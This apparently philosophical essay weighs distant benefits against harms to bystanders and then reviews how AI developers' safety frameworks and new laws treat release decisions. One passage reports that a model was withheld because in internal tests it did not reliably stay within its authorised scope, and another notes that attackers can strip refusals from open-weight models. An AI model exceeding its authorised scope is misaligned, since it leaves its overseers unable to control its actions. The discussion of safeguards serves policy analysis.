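Strict exclusion implies that no amount of distant good can outweigh harm to a bystander. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, calls this structure *lexical priority*, meaning that one reason always outweighs another, however much of the lesser good is at stake. One of his examples is Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. Huemer asks how such a rule applies to an act that has only some chance of doing what the rule forbids. Each of the three natural answers causes trouble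 for exclusion.

If the rule applies whenever an act has any chance of killing a bystander, no distant good could justify sending out a delivery van. But if it applies only when a death is certain, it will hardly ever apply, and even the directors of the software company could avoid it by saying that perhaps nobody would die.

The remaining option is a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is a 1% chance of killing a bystander, and a town wants to build two flood barriers at opposite ends of a valley. Blasting the rock for each barrier has a 0.8% chance of killing a passer-by, and each barrier will save 100 people in 30 years. Each risk is below the cut-off, so the town may build either barrier, whether or not it builds the other. But the chance that at least one of the two blasts kills somebody is

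1 − 0.992² ≈ 1.6%

The rule therefore forbids the town to build both, although neither barrier makes the other any more dangerous.

One response is to count all of an agent's risks together. Huemer tests this on courts that convict people only when the chance that they are innocent is one in 100,000, a thousandth of the cut-off. After a million convictions, these courts will have punished about ten innocent people, so the rule would forbid almost any system of criminal justice in a large society. If each juror counts only his own risks, a juror who has served before may need stronger evidence than a first-time juror in the same trial.

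Another response is to limit the risk to each individual. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a just war, and save many more lives than he takes, in either of two ways. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million people. Under a 10% limit, he may destroy the city but not shoot the man.

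Huemer's own solution gives every reason a finite weight. If the certainty of killing someone has weight *W*, a probability *p* of killing someone has weight *p* × *W*. If justifying one death requires saving five lives, a 0.8% risk of killing someone requires 0.04 expected lives saved, and two such risks require 0.08. The barriers save 200 people, so the town may build both.

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, agrees that fixed cut-offs fail but thinks absolute constraints can survive in other forms. One is to compare acts first by how wrong they are expected to be, and to consider the good they do only to break ties. On this view, the slightest risk of wrongdoing outweighs any amount of good, so if killing a passer-by would be a wrong of this kind, the town would have to let the valley flood.

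Another proposal is to cap the value of good that someone achieves by doing wrong. Suppose that killing a bystander counts as 100 and the good achieved by it can never count as more than 90. No amount of good could then justify an act that is certain to kill the bystander, but enough good could justify an act with an 80% chance of doing so. Lee-Stronach's rationale is that the value of doing good depends partly on not wronging people to achieve it. He recognises that it is hard to explain why one person's rescue should count for less because others benefit too. Neither proposal supports a special rule about distance, since both would apply equally if the barriers were going to save 200 people tonight.

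### Roads, vaccines and medicines

Many useful projects kill a few people soon and save many more later. The figures in these three examples are invented:

- *Road.* Lorries building a bypass kill one pedestrian. The bypass then takes traffic out of a town centre, which saves two lives a year for 50 years.
- *Vaccine.* A live vaccine sometimes spreads from the vaccinated children to their neighbours and kills two of them. It saves five people in the first year and 95 over the next 20.
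- *Medicine.* A new heart drug makes some patients drowsy, and they kill four other road users. It saves ten patients in the first year and 300 later.

In the table, every life saved after the first year counts as a distant good. The threshold is 1,000 expected lives, as in the earlier table for the software case.

| | Lives needed at five to one | Exclusion | Discounting to one tenth | Threshold | Full weight |
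|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 5 | 2 | 11.8 | 2 | 100 |
| Vaccine | 10 | 5 | 14.5 | 5 | 100 |
| Medicine | 20 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 310 |

Exclusion and the threshold forbid all three projects, while discounting to one tenth permits them. A defender of exclusion could count goods that arrive a little later. The bypass has saved four people after two years and six after three, so it is permissible if "distant" means more than three years away but forbidden if it means more than two. It is hard to believe that one year could determine whether building the bypass is permissible.

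He could instead exclude only *improbable* goods, so that the fairly reliable benefits of roads and vaccines would still count. That version would forbid less of ordinary life, but it still needs a rule about which acts to judge together.

A more promising defence of the vaccine is that the neighbours also benefit, because there is less disease around them for the next 20 years. This is a good reason to permit the vaccine, but it counts benefits that arrive long after the deaths, so anyone who relies on it can no longer exclude goods just because they arrive late.

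Everyday driving raises a different problem. MacAskill and Mogensen put American road deaths at about 100 a day, and many of the trips that lead to them are for convenience. Fried argues that we can regulate such conduct only by principles that let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one. That challenges the view that convenience can never count against deaths. But the convenience is immediate, so the driving example has no bearing on whether *distance* matters.

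A lower threshold would permit these projects, but any threshold can make permissibility depend on how projects are grouped. Suppose two projects each kill ten bystanders and are each expected to save 600 people in 20 years. If a project must be expected to save at least 1,000 lives, both are impermissible. If they are presented as a single programme that kills 20 people and is expected to save 1,200, the programme is permissible, although the ratio of lives saved to lives lost is still 60 to one. A threshold may still be useful as an exception for disasters, but it is a poor rule for ordinary projects.

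Of the three versions, only discounting survives as a general principle, though exclusion may keep its use as a working rule for military commanders.

How heavily we discount distant lives still matters. The vaccine is justified only if the later lives count for at least about 5% of their full weight. The threshold is a little over 3% for the road and the medicine, and 20% for the medical research in the software case. A critic who counts distant lives at 10% of their full weight can therefore accept all three ordinary projects and still oppose publishing the tool.

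## Does the prospect of catastrophe change the answer?

Requiring benefits to reach a minimum size is a poor rule for roads and vaccines, but disasters may be different. The prospect of catastrophe can count for or against an act. Harming bystanders may be the only way to prevent a catastrophe, or an act that does some good may also risk causing one.

### Supreme emergency

Early in the Second World War, the British government feared that Germany was about to win and that fighting within the rules of war could not stop it. The Royal Air Force began bombing German cities to hit the people who lived there. This was terror bombing, which the doctrine of double effect condemns.

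Walzer still defends the first stage of the bombing. He argues that a state may deliberately attack civilians in a *supreme emergency*, a phrase he took from Churchill. As Bellamy explains in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (2004), an emergency is supreme only if the danger is both imminent and horrifying, such as a large-scale massacre rather than an ordinary defeat. Walzer thinks Britain met both conditions from 1940 until 1942, by which time the United States and the Soviet Union had entered the war and Germany had begun to lose battles. He condemns the later raids, and thinks even the early ones violated the rights of the people they killed.

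Walzer admits that he simplifies the history. He assumes that Britain stood alone and had no other way to fight. Bellamy points out that Australia, Canada and India were helping, and argues that leaders always have better options than attacking civilians. In *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, Lund (2011) replies to Walzer's critics that the exception is narrow and consistent with the rest of Walzer's theory.

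Bellamy would never permit deliberate attacks on civilians, but in an emergency he would let leaders take greater risks with civilians who live near military targets. So even someone who absolutely forbids intentional killing can accept that preventing a catastrophe justifies more deaths as a side effect, which is how the ten people die in the software case.

### Two narrower accounts

Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, thinks Walzer's exception is too vague, because Walzer sometimes writes of a threat to civilisation or to morality itself, and sometimes of a threat to a single community's survival and freedom. Primoratz would allow deliberate attacks on civilians only to prevent a *moral disaster*, meaning the extermination of an entire people or its violent expulsion from its land. Losing political independence does not qualify, and neither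 does enslavement, because enslaved people can still hope for freedom. He thinks the bombing of German cities was indefensible from the start.

Primoratz also demands better evidence than Walzer does. Walzer thought leaders in a supreme emergency have to gamble, because nobody can calculate the odds. Primoratz answers that they would be gambling with innocent people's lives, so they need very strong reasons to believe that the attack will work and that nothing else will. The directors of the software company have no such evidence for their fourth good, helping to avert a later disaster with their revenue. They may not need evidence as strong, because they don't intend anyone's death, but they can't even say what the disaster is.

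Benbaji (2010), in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, tries to solve Daniel Statman's puzzle about two judgments that a simple count of lives cannot jointly explain. The first is that, on the usual understanding of supreme emergency, a small nation about to be exterminated by a large state may use weapons of mass destruction if nothing else can save it, even if this kills more innocent people than it saves. The second is that the United States may not divert an asteroid from New York to Libya, even if that would save hundreds of thousands of people.

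Benbaji explains this by arguing that some murders are worse than others. A murderer who kills for money may still know that his victim has rights, whereas the Nazis built a plan for the world on the belief that certain people had none. Benbaji calls killings based on that belief *dehumanizing*, and he thinks that preventing them on a large scale can justify killing more people in a way that is not dehumanizing. The exemption does not apply to an asteroid, because the deaths it would cause are not dehumanizing killings.

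This argument gives too little weight to the numbers. If the small nation has 500,000 people and kills two million innocent people to survive, it kills four for each person it saves. The same reasoning might let us kill four bystanders to save one person from a murderer who denies that she has any rights. Each of the four would lose as much as she would, and it is hard to see why the murderer's beliefs should count so heavily against them. Benbaji acknowledges that his argument seems to extend to small cases, and he discusses the problem elsewhere.

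He thinks the number of people at risk does matter somewhat. He would allow the dehumanizing interrogation of one innocent scientist if that were the only way to prevent an accidental nuclear catastrophe.

### What imminence adds

Bellamy distinguishes two requirements in Walzer's use of "imminent". The danger must be real and present, and it must leave leaders with no alternative. If we already know how probable the disaster is, the first requirement adds little. The second concerns whether anyone can safely wait.

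Suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of killing 100,000 people, and a government can prevent it by an act that kills 1,000 bystanders. Next year, scientists will know for certain whether the disaster is coming.

| | Expected bystander deaths | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Act today | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Wait a year, then act only if necessary | 500 | 50,000 |

If the act will still work next year, the government should wait, because there is a 50% chance it will learn that it doesn't need to kill anyone. If today is the last chance, acting saves 50 people for each one it kills, whether the disaster would strike tomorrow or in ten years. As in self-defence, imminence matters mainly because it usually means this is the last chance to act.

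In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer allows a first strike against an enemy's army if there is a "sufficient threat", even when an attack is not imminent. The enemy must show an intention to do harm and be actively preparing for it, and waiting must greatly increase the danger. He thinks Israel met this standard when it attacked Egypt in June 1967, although Egypt probably had no immediate plan to attack.

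He may be stricter about bombing cities because it kills people who threaten nobody, and because leaders can easily persuade themselves that disaster is coming. Both are good reasons to demand more evidence before killing civilians.

### Threshold deontology

Supreme emergency is one case of a more general idea, threshold deontology. Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Threshold deontologists add that such acts become permissible once enough is at stake. As Larry Alexander describes the view in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), killing or torturing an innocent person to save two or three others is wrong, but it becomes permissible or even obligatory when enough people are in danger.

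Alexander thinks any such threshold is arbitrary. Suppose it is 1,000 lives, and 999 people are trapped in a mine. The rescuers can free them only by killing an innocent man, and since 999 is below the threshold, they must let them die. But if a passer-by then falls down the shaft, 1,000 people are in danger, and the rescuers may kill the innocent man to save them all, including the 999 they previously had to let die.

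*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) sums up Alexander's worry as a charge that deontologists add thresholds only to escape counterexamples. The charge is fair if the first 999 lives count for nothing and the next one makes all 1,000 count. But a threshold deontologist can instead hold that the reason against killing the man is always about as strong as the reason to save 1,000 people. The 999 lives then count in full but fall just short, and one more life tips the balance, just as one more gram can tip a pair of scales.

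She still can't prove that the right number is 1,000 instead of 800, or that the right ratio for side effects is five to one. But we can be confident that saving two people is too little to justify killing the man and that saving a billion is enough.

This kind of threshold concerns how much good is needed to justify deliberate killing. It differs from the one in the threshold version of the principle about distant goods, because a threshold deontologist can count a life saved in 50 years exactly like a life saved tonight.

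### Nuclear escalation in Ukraine

The act itself can also risk a catastrophe, as in Hurka's example of a NATO war to free Czechoslovakia in 1968. McMahan (2024), in *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War*, raises the same problem for a country defending itself. He considers Ukraine's war against Russia clearly just, but argues that the danger of nuclear escalation may make it impermissible for Ukraine to achieve all its just goals.

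Noam Chomsky had argued that Ukraine should make concessions, partly to prevent more Ukrainian deaths. McMahan disagrees because he thinks Ukrainians have the right to decide whether to bear the risks of war or accept subjugation. But they can't make that choice for people in other countries, so he agrees with Chomsky that the risk to the rest of the world could make the war disproportionate. He thinks this risk clearly rules out direct intervention by NATO, but he sees little danger in continuing to supply the types of weapons Ukraine's allies had already provided.

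Even a small probability of catastrophe can matter. Suppose that recapturing one more province would save 50,000 people from death under occupation but add a one-in-1,000 chance of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people elsewhere. That is 100,000 expected deaths, twice the number of people saved. The five-to-one ratio would allow an added risk of at most one in 10,000.

Durham University's *Ukraine must not capitulate to a forced deal with Russia* (2025) argues that Ukraine is fighting to save people from domination, not just to save lives, so mounting deaths will not soon make the war disproportionate. This reply is strong when the people dying would otherwise live under Russian rule, but much weaker when they live on another continent and have no part in the war.

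McMahan accepts an uncomfortable implication of his argument, that an aggressor can make resistance wrong by threatening something terrible enough. *The Limited Reach of Ad Bellum Proportionality* (2025) denies that proportionality limits a state's decision to fight in self-defence at all. It argues that states would ignore such a limit, and that aggressors would have less to fear if states obeyed it. It also argues that nobody can tell beforehand whether a war will be disproportionate, so all states would do better to agree on a rule that exempts defensive wars.

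The loss of deterrence matters, but a state can take it into account when deciding whether to fight. McMahan already counts deterrence in Ukraine's favour, citing the economist Paul Krugman's view that Russia's failures have made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan less likely. That benefit is uncertain and depends on another government's decision. Nuclear war is unlikely and would also depend on another government's decision. Anyone who excludes distant goods for those reasons has to explain why the nuclear risk should still count.

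### When caution points both ways

Giving in to a nuclear threat carries its own risks, since other governments may learn that such threats work. Suppose that intervening in a war adds a 1% chance of nuclear war now, while standing aside adds a 2% chance over the next 20 years. A government that ignored the later danger would stand aside, wrongly believing that this carried less risk.

People often appeal to precaution when nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. In the Rio Declaration, governments at a 1992 United Nations conference adopted a mild precautionary rule. It states that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. A much stronger version forbids any activity until somebody has shown that it is safe.

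The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version forbids everything, including the precautions it is meant to require. Suppose governments could cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Spraying might disrupt the rains and starve 10 million people, but without it, warming might starve 50 million. Nobody can show that either spraying or waiting is safe.

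Sunstein proposes a narrower *Anti-Catastrophe Principle* for cases where regulators can't assign probabilities to the dangers. They should compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while considering the losses the precaution itself would cause. In this case, that favours spraying. Weighing those losses is essential because governments might otherwise have to spray even if spraying were certain to starve 9 million people, as long as they could not rule out the 50 million deaths from warming.

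Comparing worst cases also ignores the difference between killing people and failing to save them. The governments would kill the victims of spraying, but they would only be failing to save the victims of warming, assuming they did not cause the warming. If they must save five people for each one they kill, 10 million deaths from spraying weigh as much as 50 million from waiting, and any more deaths from spraying would favour waiting.

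A defender of precaution can therefore answer Sunstein's objection by giving more weight to the harms we cause. That avoids the deadlock, but waiting still isn't always the cautious choice. If warming might starve 500 million people, spraying would be more cautious even with that extra weight.

### Astronomically large goods

The largest distant goods come from the possibility that humanity will survive for billions of years and settle other parts of the universe. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates how many potential human lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. His more conservative estimate is about 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. If computers could run conscious minds, the figure would be about 10²⁹.

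If all these possible lives count in full, almost any harm today becomes easy to justify:

| Effect of an act | Expected extra lives | Deaths it could offset at five to one |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to bring settlement forward by one second | 100 trillion | 20 trillion |
| One-in-a-billion chance of doing so | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| One-in-a-trillion chance of doing so | 100 | 20 |

Twenty trillion is 2,500 times the number of people now alive. Even the one-in-a-trillion chance would count for as much as all the medical research in the software case. The directors could justify almost anything by claiming it might speed up civilisation very slightly.

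Bostrom uses his estimate to argue that utilitarians should care far more about avoiding extinction than about speed, because extinction would lose the whole future while delay loses only a small part of it. On his figures, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This gives utilitarians a strong reason to be cautious about dangerous technologies. Bostrom does not use his estimate to defend harming anyone, but his argument also means that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh a great many deaths.

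Ignoring probabilities below some minimum, such as one in a million, would avoid these results, but it brings back the problem of grouping, even for a single danger. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that what we ignore depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose a dam has a one-in-1,000 chance of bursting and drowning a town. If we treat each of the 10,000 places where it might burst as a separate possibility, each has only a one-in-10-million chance, and we would ignore them all.

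A better response to the table is to ask whether the extra lives are the kind of good that can justify killing anyone.

### Saving people and creating people

Preventing extinction saves the people who would otherwise die and allows later generations to exist. If humanity dies out, about 8 billion people lose the rest of their lives, but the trillions who might have lived later lose nothing, because they never exist. Settling the galaxies one second sooner may add a vast number of happy people without necessarily saving anyone.

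Many theories treat these goods differently. The table shows whether each could help to justify harm to bystanders.

| View | Saving people from extinction | Creating extra happy lives |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Yes | Yes |
| Only effects on people who exist anyway count | Yes | No |
| Contractualism | Yes, if their complaints are strong enough | No |
| Goods count only against comparable harms | Yes | Probably not |
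| Hurka's view of war | Yes, if it is part of a just cause | No |

Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, so they give equal weight to well-being gained by saving people and by adding them. On a second view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone who exists whichever way we choose. Contractualists reach a similar result because a person who never exists has no complaint. The rule of comparable harms probably excludes extra lives too, since failing to create someone does not harm her.

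Someone can also believe that a world with more happy people is better and deny that we may kill anyone to bring it about. The ten patients can object that publication takes their lives from them, whereas nobody can make a similar objection on behalf of people who were never born.

The distinction does not depend on when people live. If an asteroid will hit the Earth in 150 years, its victims will be real people whose lives end early, and diverting it will save them. This is a problem for the second view, because almost anything we do now will change who is alive in 150 years, as even a drive to the shops might, so hardly any of the victims strictly "exist anyway". The view is more plausible if it counts the premature death of whoever is alive at the time but gives no weight to making the population larger.

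Excluding extra lives removes the astronomical numbers but not the very small probabilities. Without the medical research, the software company is 20 lives short of the 50 it needs. A one-in-400-million chance that its later work will save 8 billion people from extinction comes to 20 expected lives, which closes the gap. Contractualists who compare each person's prospects could resist this argument, because people in the poor towns, where nobody makes the repairs, each face an extra risk of 50 in a million. That is 20,000 times the improvement in anyone's chance of surviving.

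Those who add up expected lives need evidence that the chance is one in 400 million, rather than one in 400 billion or zero. The directors have no way to tell these apart. They would also have to consider the chance that their tool helps to *cause* human extinction. If that chance were also one in 400 million, it would add 20 expected deaths to the original ten, and at five lives saved for each expected death, the company would need to save 150 people instead of 50.

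## What do developers and governments count when they decide on release?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta now make decisions like the one facing the software company. They build *frontier models*, the most capable AI systems of their day, and some of the newest can find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software. Each company has published a framework for judging when a model is safe enough to release. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first framework, 11 other companies followed, and the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

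The frameworks deal only with enormous harms. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's framework covers dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and other company documents cover lesser harms. A tool that killed ten hospital patients would fall far below either level.

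### What the companies' frameworks weigh

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges that highly capable AI brings significant benefits and new risks, but its test for release concerns the risks. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains further. A model that might help cure cancer must meet the same standard as one that writes advertisements. This resembles the near-zero limit that the Zika panel set for bystanders, which did not rise with the value of the research. Still, someone at OpenAI has to judge what is sufficient, and the hoped-for benefits may influence that judgment even if they are not given as a reason.

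OpenAI may relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). It would first have to confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) that a new framework was on the way, but the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest published.

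Anthropic openly counts benefits when it decides on release. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain whether Anthropic believes its models' benefits justify their risks, and if so, why. The policy doesn't set a ratio of benefits to risks or exclude any kind of benefit.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes benefits that are very large and mostly distant. He predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, greatly speed up economic growth, and strengthen democracy. He also argues that refusing to build it might leave it to authoritarian governments. Anthropic's policy doesn't separate these benefits, although under the rule of comparable harms the cures could count against deaths and most of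 the economic growth could not.

The policy also includes a benefit similar to the software company's fourth good, revenue that pays for work against some later disaster. When Anthropic relies on comparisons with its rivals, it must describe the benefits of continuing, including its "ability to contribute to AI safety research and policy development". This work benefits the public only if Anthropic stays at the frontier, its research succeeds, and other developers or governments use the results. The people who endorse this justification also run the company that gains from it. Anthropic has partly recognised this conflict of interest. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve a Risk Report, but when comparisons with rivals play a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, must also approve it.

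### Counting only what one adds

Anthropic calls these comparisons *marginal risk analysis*. Suppose criminals use a rival's model to kill 100 people a year, and releasing a second, equally dangerous model would raise the total to 104. If the second developer counts everything criminals could do with its model, it has to weigh 100 deaths against the benefits, but if it counts only the deaths its release adds, it has to weigh four. If release is justified only when it saves five lives for each death, the model would have to save 500 people a year by the first count and 20 by the second.

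Once both models are available, the first developer can make the same calculation about the second. Each developer is then responsible for only four deaths, which leaves 96 for which nobody is responsible. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. This informs readers of the size of the danger but doesn't prevent the release.

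Rivals also affect when Anthropic must wait. Its original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February, reasoning that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It writes that this situation has not yet arisen.

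Anthropic now promises to delay only if it has, or will soon have, a *highly capable* model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company clarified in April that it remains free to pause at other times.

A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold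 met, based on what it expected from *future* models. Outsiders cannot fully check that forecast, because Anthropic withheld some of the evidence.

Even so, the promise to delay may never apply. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. With rivals that close, Anthropic could seldom have clear evidence that none would soon catch up.

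### Google, Meta and a comparison

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, describes protocols that address severe risks and also enable the company's "innovation and deployment". Benefits are therefore part of the framework's purpose, but that is not a rule for weighing them against harm. In the February 2025 version, Google warned that its use of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the new version is better on security but still depends on Google's internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

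Meta replaced its framework the same month. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the new Advanced AI Scaling Framework as a more rigorous version of the old one. Under the 2025 framework, Meta took the benefits of its technology into account and looked for catastrophes that a model would "uniquely enable". Danger was therefore defined partly by comparison with rival models, since a model does not uniquely enable something that people can already do with another.

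| Framework | How benefits enter | Can a rival's conduct relax a safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | As a reason to build AI; the test for release concerns risk | Yes, on conditions |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The company must explain whether benefits justify the risks | Yes; the duty to delay also ends with its lead |
| Google, April 2026 | Innovation and deployment are among its purposes | The 2025 version allowed for it |
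| Meta, April 2026 | The 2025 version took them into account | The 2025 version focused on what a model uniquely enabled |

The companies' treatment of rivals differs from any rule about distant goods. Under OpenAI's framework, a competitor's release this week might lead the company to lower its safeguards, but a benefit 20 years away does not.

### What the laws require

Lawmakers have mostly required developers to explain how they manage risk, without telling them which benefits to count. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish information about each new frontier model and report serious incidents to the state. The act focuses on catastrophes in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion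 of damage. Developers do not need the state's permission to release a model, and the act does not require them to show that its benefits outweigh the danger.

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but a developer can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs has to define levels of risk in advance, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. This is closer to a test for release than California's act is, although the developer applies it to itself.

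New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that dropped this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. California's legislature had passed a bill with a similar prohibition, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

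| Law or code | Main demand before release | Separate step for weighing benefits? | "Unreasonable risk" test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer judges the remaining risk acceptable | No | No |
| California's act | The developer publishes and follows a framework | No | No |
| New York's act, as amended | Much the same as California's | No | Removed |

The discarded unreasonable-risk test was the one most likely to have made courts weigh benefits. In accident law, whether a risk is unreasonable usually depends partly on what people gain by taking it, as in the Learned Hand formula. A developer accused of breaking New York's original rule could have argued that its model would speed up medical research. A judge would then have had to decide how much a distant and uncertain cure was worth, a decision the final laws leave to the company.

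Because California requires developers to follow their published frameworks, a company's own account of what counts could become binding. But Anthropic and OpenAI both keep separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published its document for California's act and the EU code in May, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic's compliance document is weaker than its voluntary policy and contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally.

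Both companies now want governments to do more. Mathur reports that Amodei would let regulators block a release, or even training, if they found the risk unacceptable. The law's definition of "unacceptable" would determine whether a regulator could accept a larger risk for a larger benefit. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI thinks that whether AI should improve itself without human direction must depend partly on "informed democratic choices" about the benefits and risks. On that view, neither the developer nor experts would have the final say on what the distant goods are worth.

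### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the closest real counterpart to the software case. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it only to selected companies and to people who maintain widely used programs, so they could find and repair weaknesses before criminals had a similar model.

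This is the less harmful alternative that the invented company lacked. It served a near good, this year's repairs, without arming the attackers, so nobody had to appeal to distant medical benefits to excuse a general release. Anthropic also gave something up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is very critical of the company, quotes Amodei's later statement that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. He thought it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sacrificed a lot through this and other cautious choices, though he thinks other considerations forced the choice in several cases.

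There is some evidence that such repairs followed. By November, according to Mathur, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and Amodei described this as representative of what AI was uncovering across the industry. The figure comes from the company and counts problems rather than prevented attacks. Some of the problems may have been trivial, and attackers might never have found others. But if even a few would have let criminals into a hospital or a bank, the benefit is real and arrived within months rather than decades.

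OpenAI followed a similar course with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. It explained that AI models were becoming able both to strengthen defences and to enable attacks at unprecedented speed and scale. By 1 September it had concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

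OpenAI released Astra two days later but limited access to some of its abilities. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber abilities. OpenAI could therefore let most customers use the model for other work without giving every criminal the same help with an attack. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of its computing power. The company and its customers bear that burden to protect outsiders, whereas the directors in the software case ask outsiders to bear the burden.

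### Waiting for better safeguards

OpenAI was stricter with the next version. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was holding the model back until it met its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a *safety case*, a written argument that a model is safe, and accepts that this slows its releases.

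OpenAI says the model was not safe enough and does not suggest that it would do too little good. A developer that simply added up expected harms and benefits might have released it anyway if the expected benefit from cures was large enough. OpenAI acted more as its framework requires, by treating the safeguards as something to complete before the benefits could begin.

Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Amodei also postponed the main training of the next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

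In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls entering the field hoping to speed up medical research, and he expects AI's benefits to be at least as great as he once imagined. But he argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers build AI, and is not a fixed amount that people must either accept or refuse. Waiting can therefore reduce the danger and keep most of the benefit.

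A developer can count every distant patient in full and still decide to delay a release. Suppose, for illustration, that AI will eventually save a million lives a year, and that a six-week delay postpones all of that benefit by six weeks. About 115,000 people then die who would have lived. If all deaths count equally, the delay is still worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people by more than about one in 870. If causing one death weighs as much as failing to prevent five, the delay only has to lower that chance by about one in 4,300.

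*Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether Anthropic gave up much by delaying training. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and Anthropic alone will decide when the safety work is good enough. It released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and the shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. The post concedes that Anthropic probably delayed something, because it also disclosed a delay to investors in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The criticism of the evidence is fair. A delay that loses the company sales is better evidence of what it gives weight to than an announcement, which shows what it wants people to believe about its reasons.

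### A release that nobody can recall

A developer that offers a model over the internet can add safeguards later or switch it off. It loses that power if it publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone can then copy the model, alter it and run it privately.

OpenAI released the weights of two models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. It acknowledged beforehand that attackers could remove the built-in refusals and that it could not withdraw the models once they were released. Its researchers therefore trained a version of the larger model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological weapons and hacking. This version was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that had not reached the High level in the company's Preparedness Framework. Compared with other developers' existing open models, it slightly increased what people could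 do in biology and did not greatly advance the state of the art.

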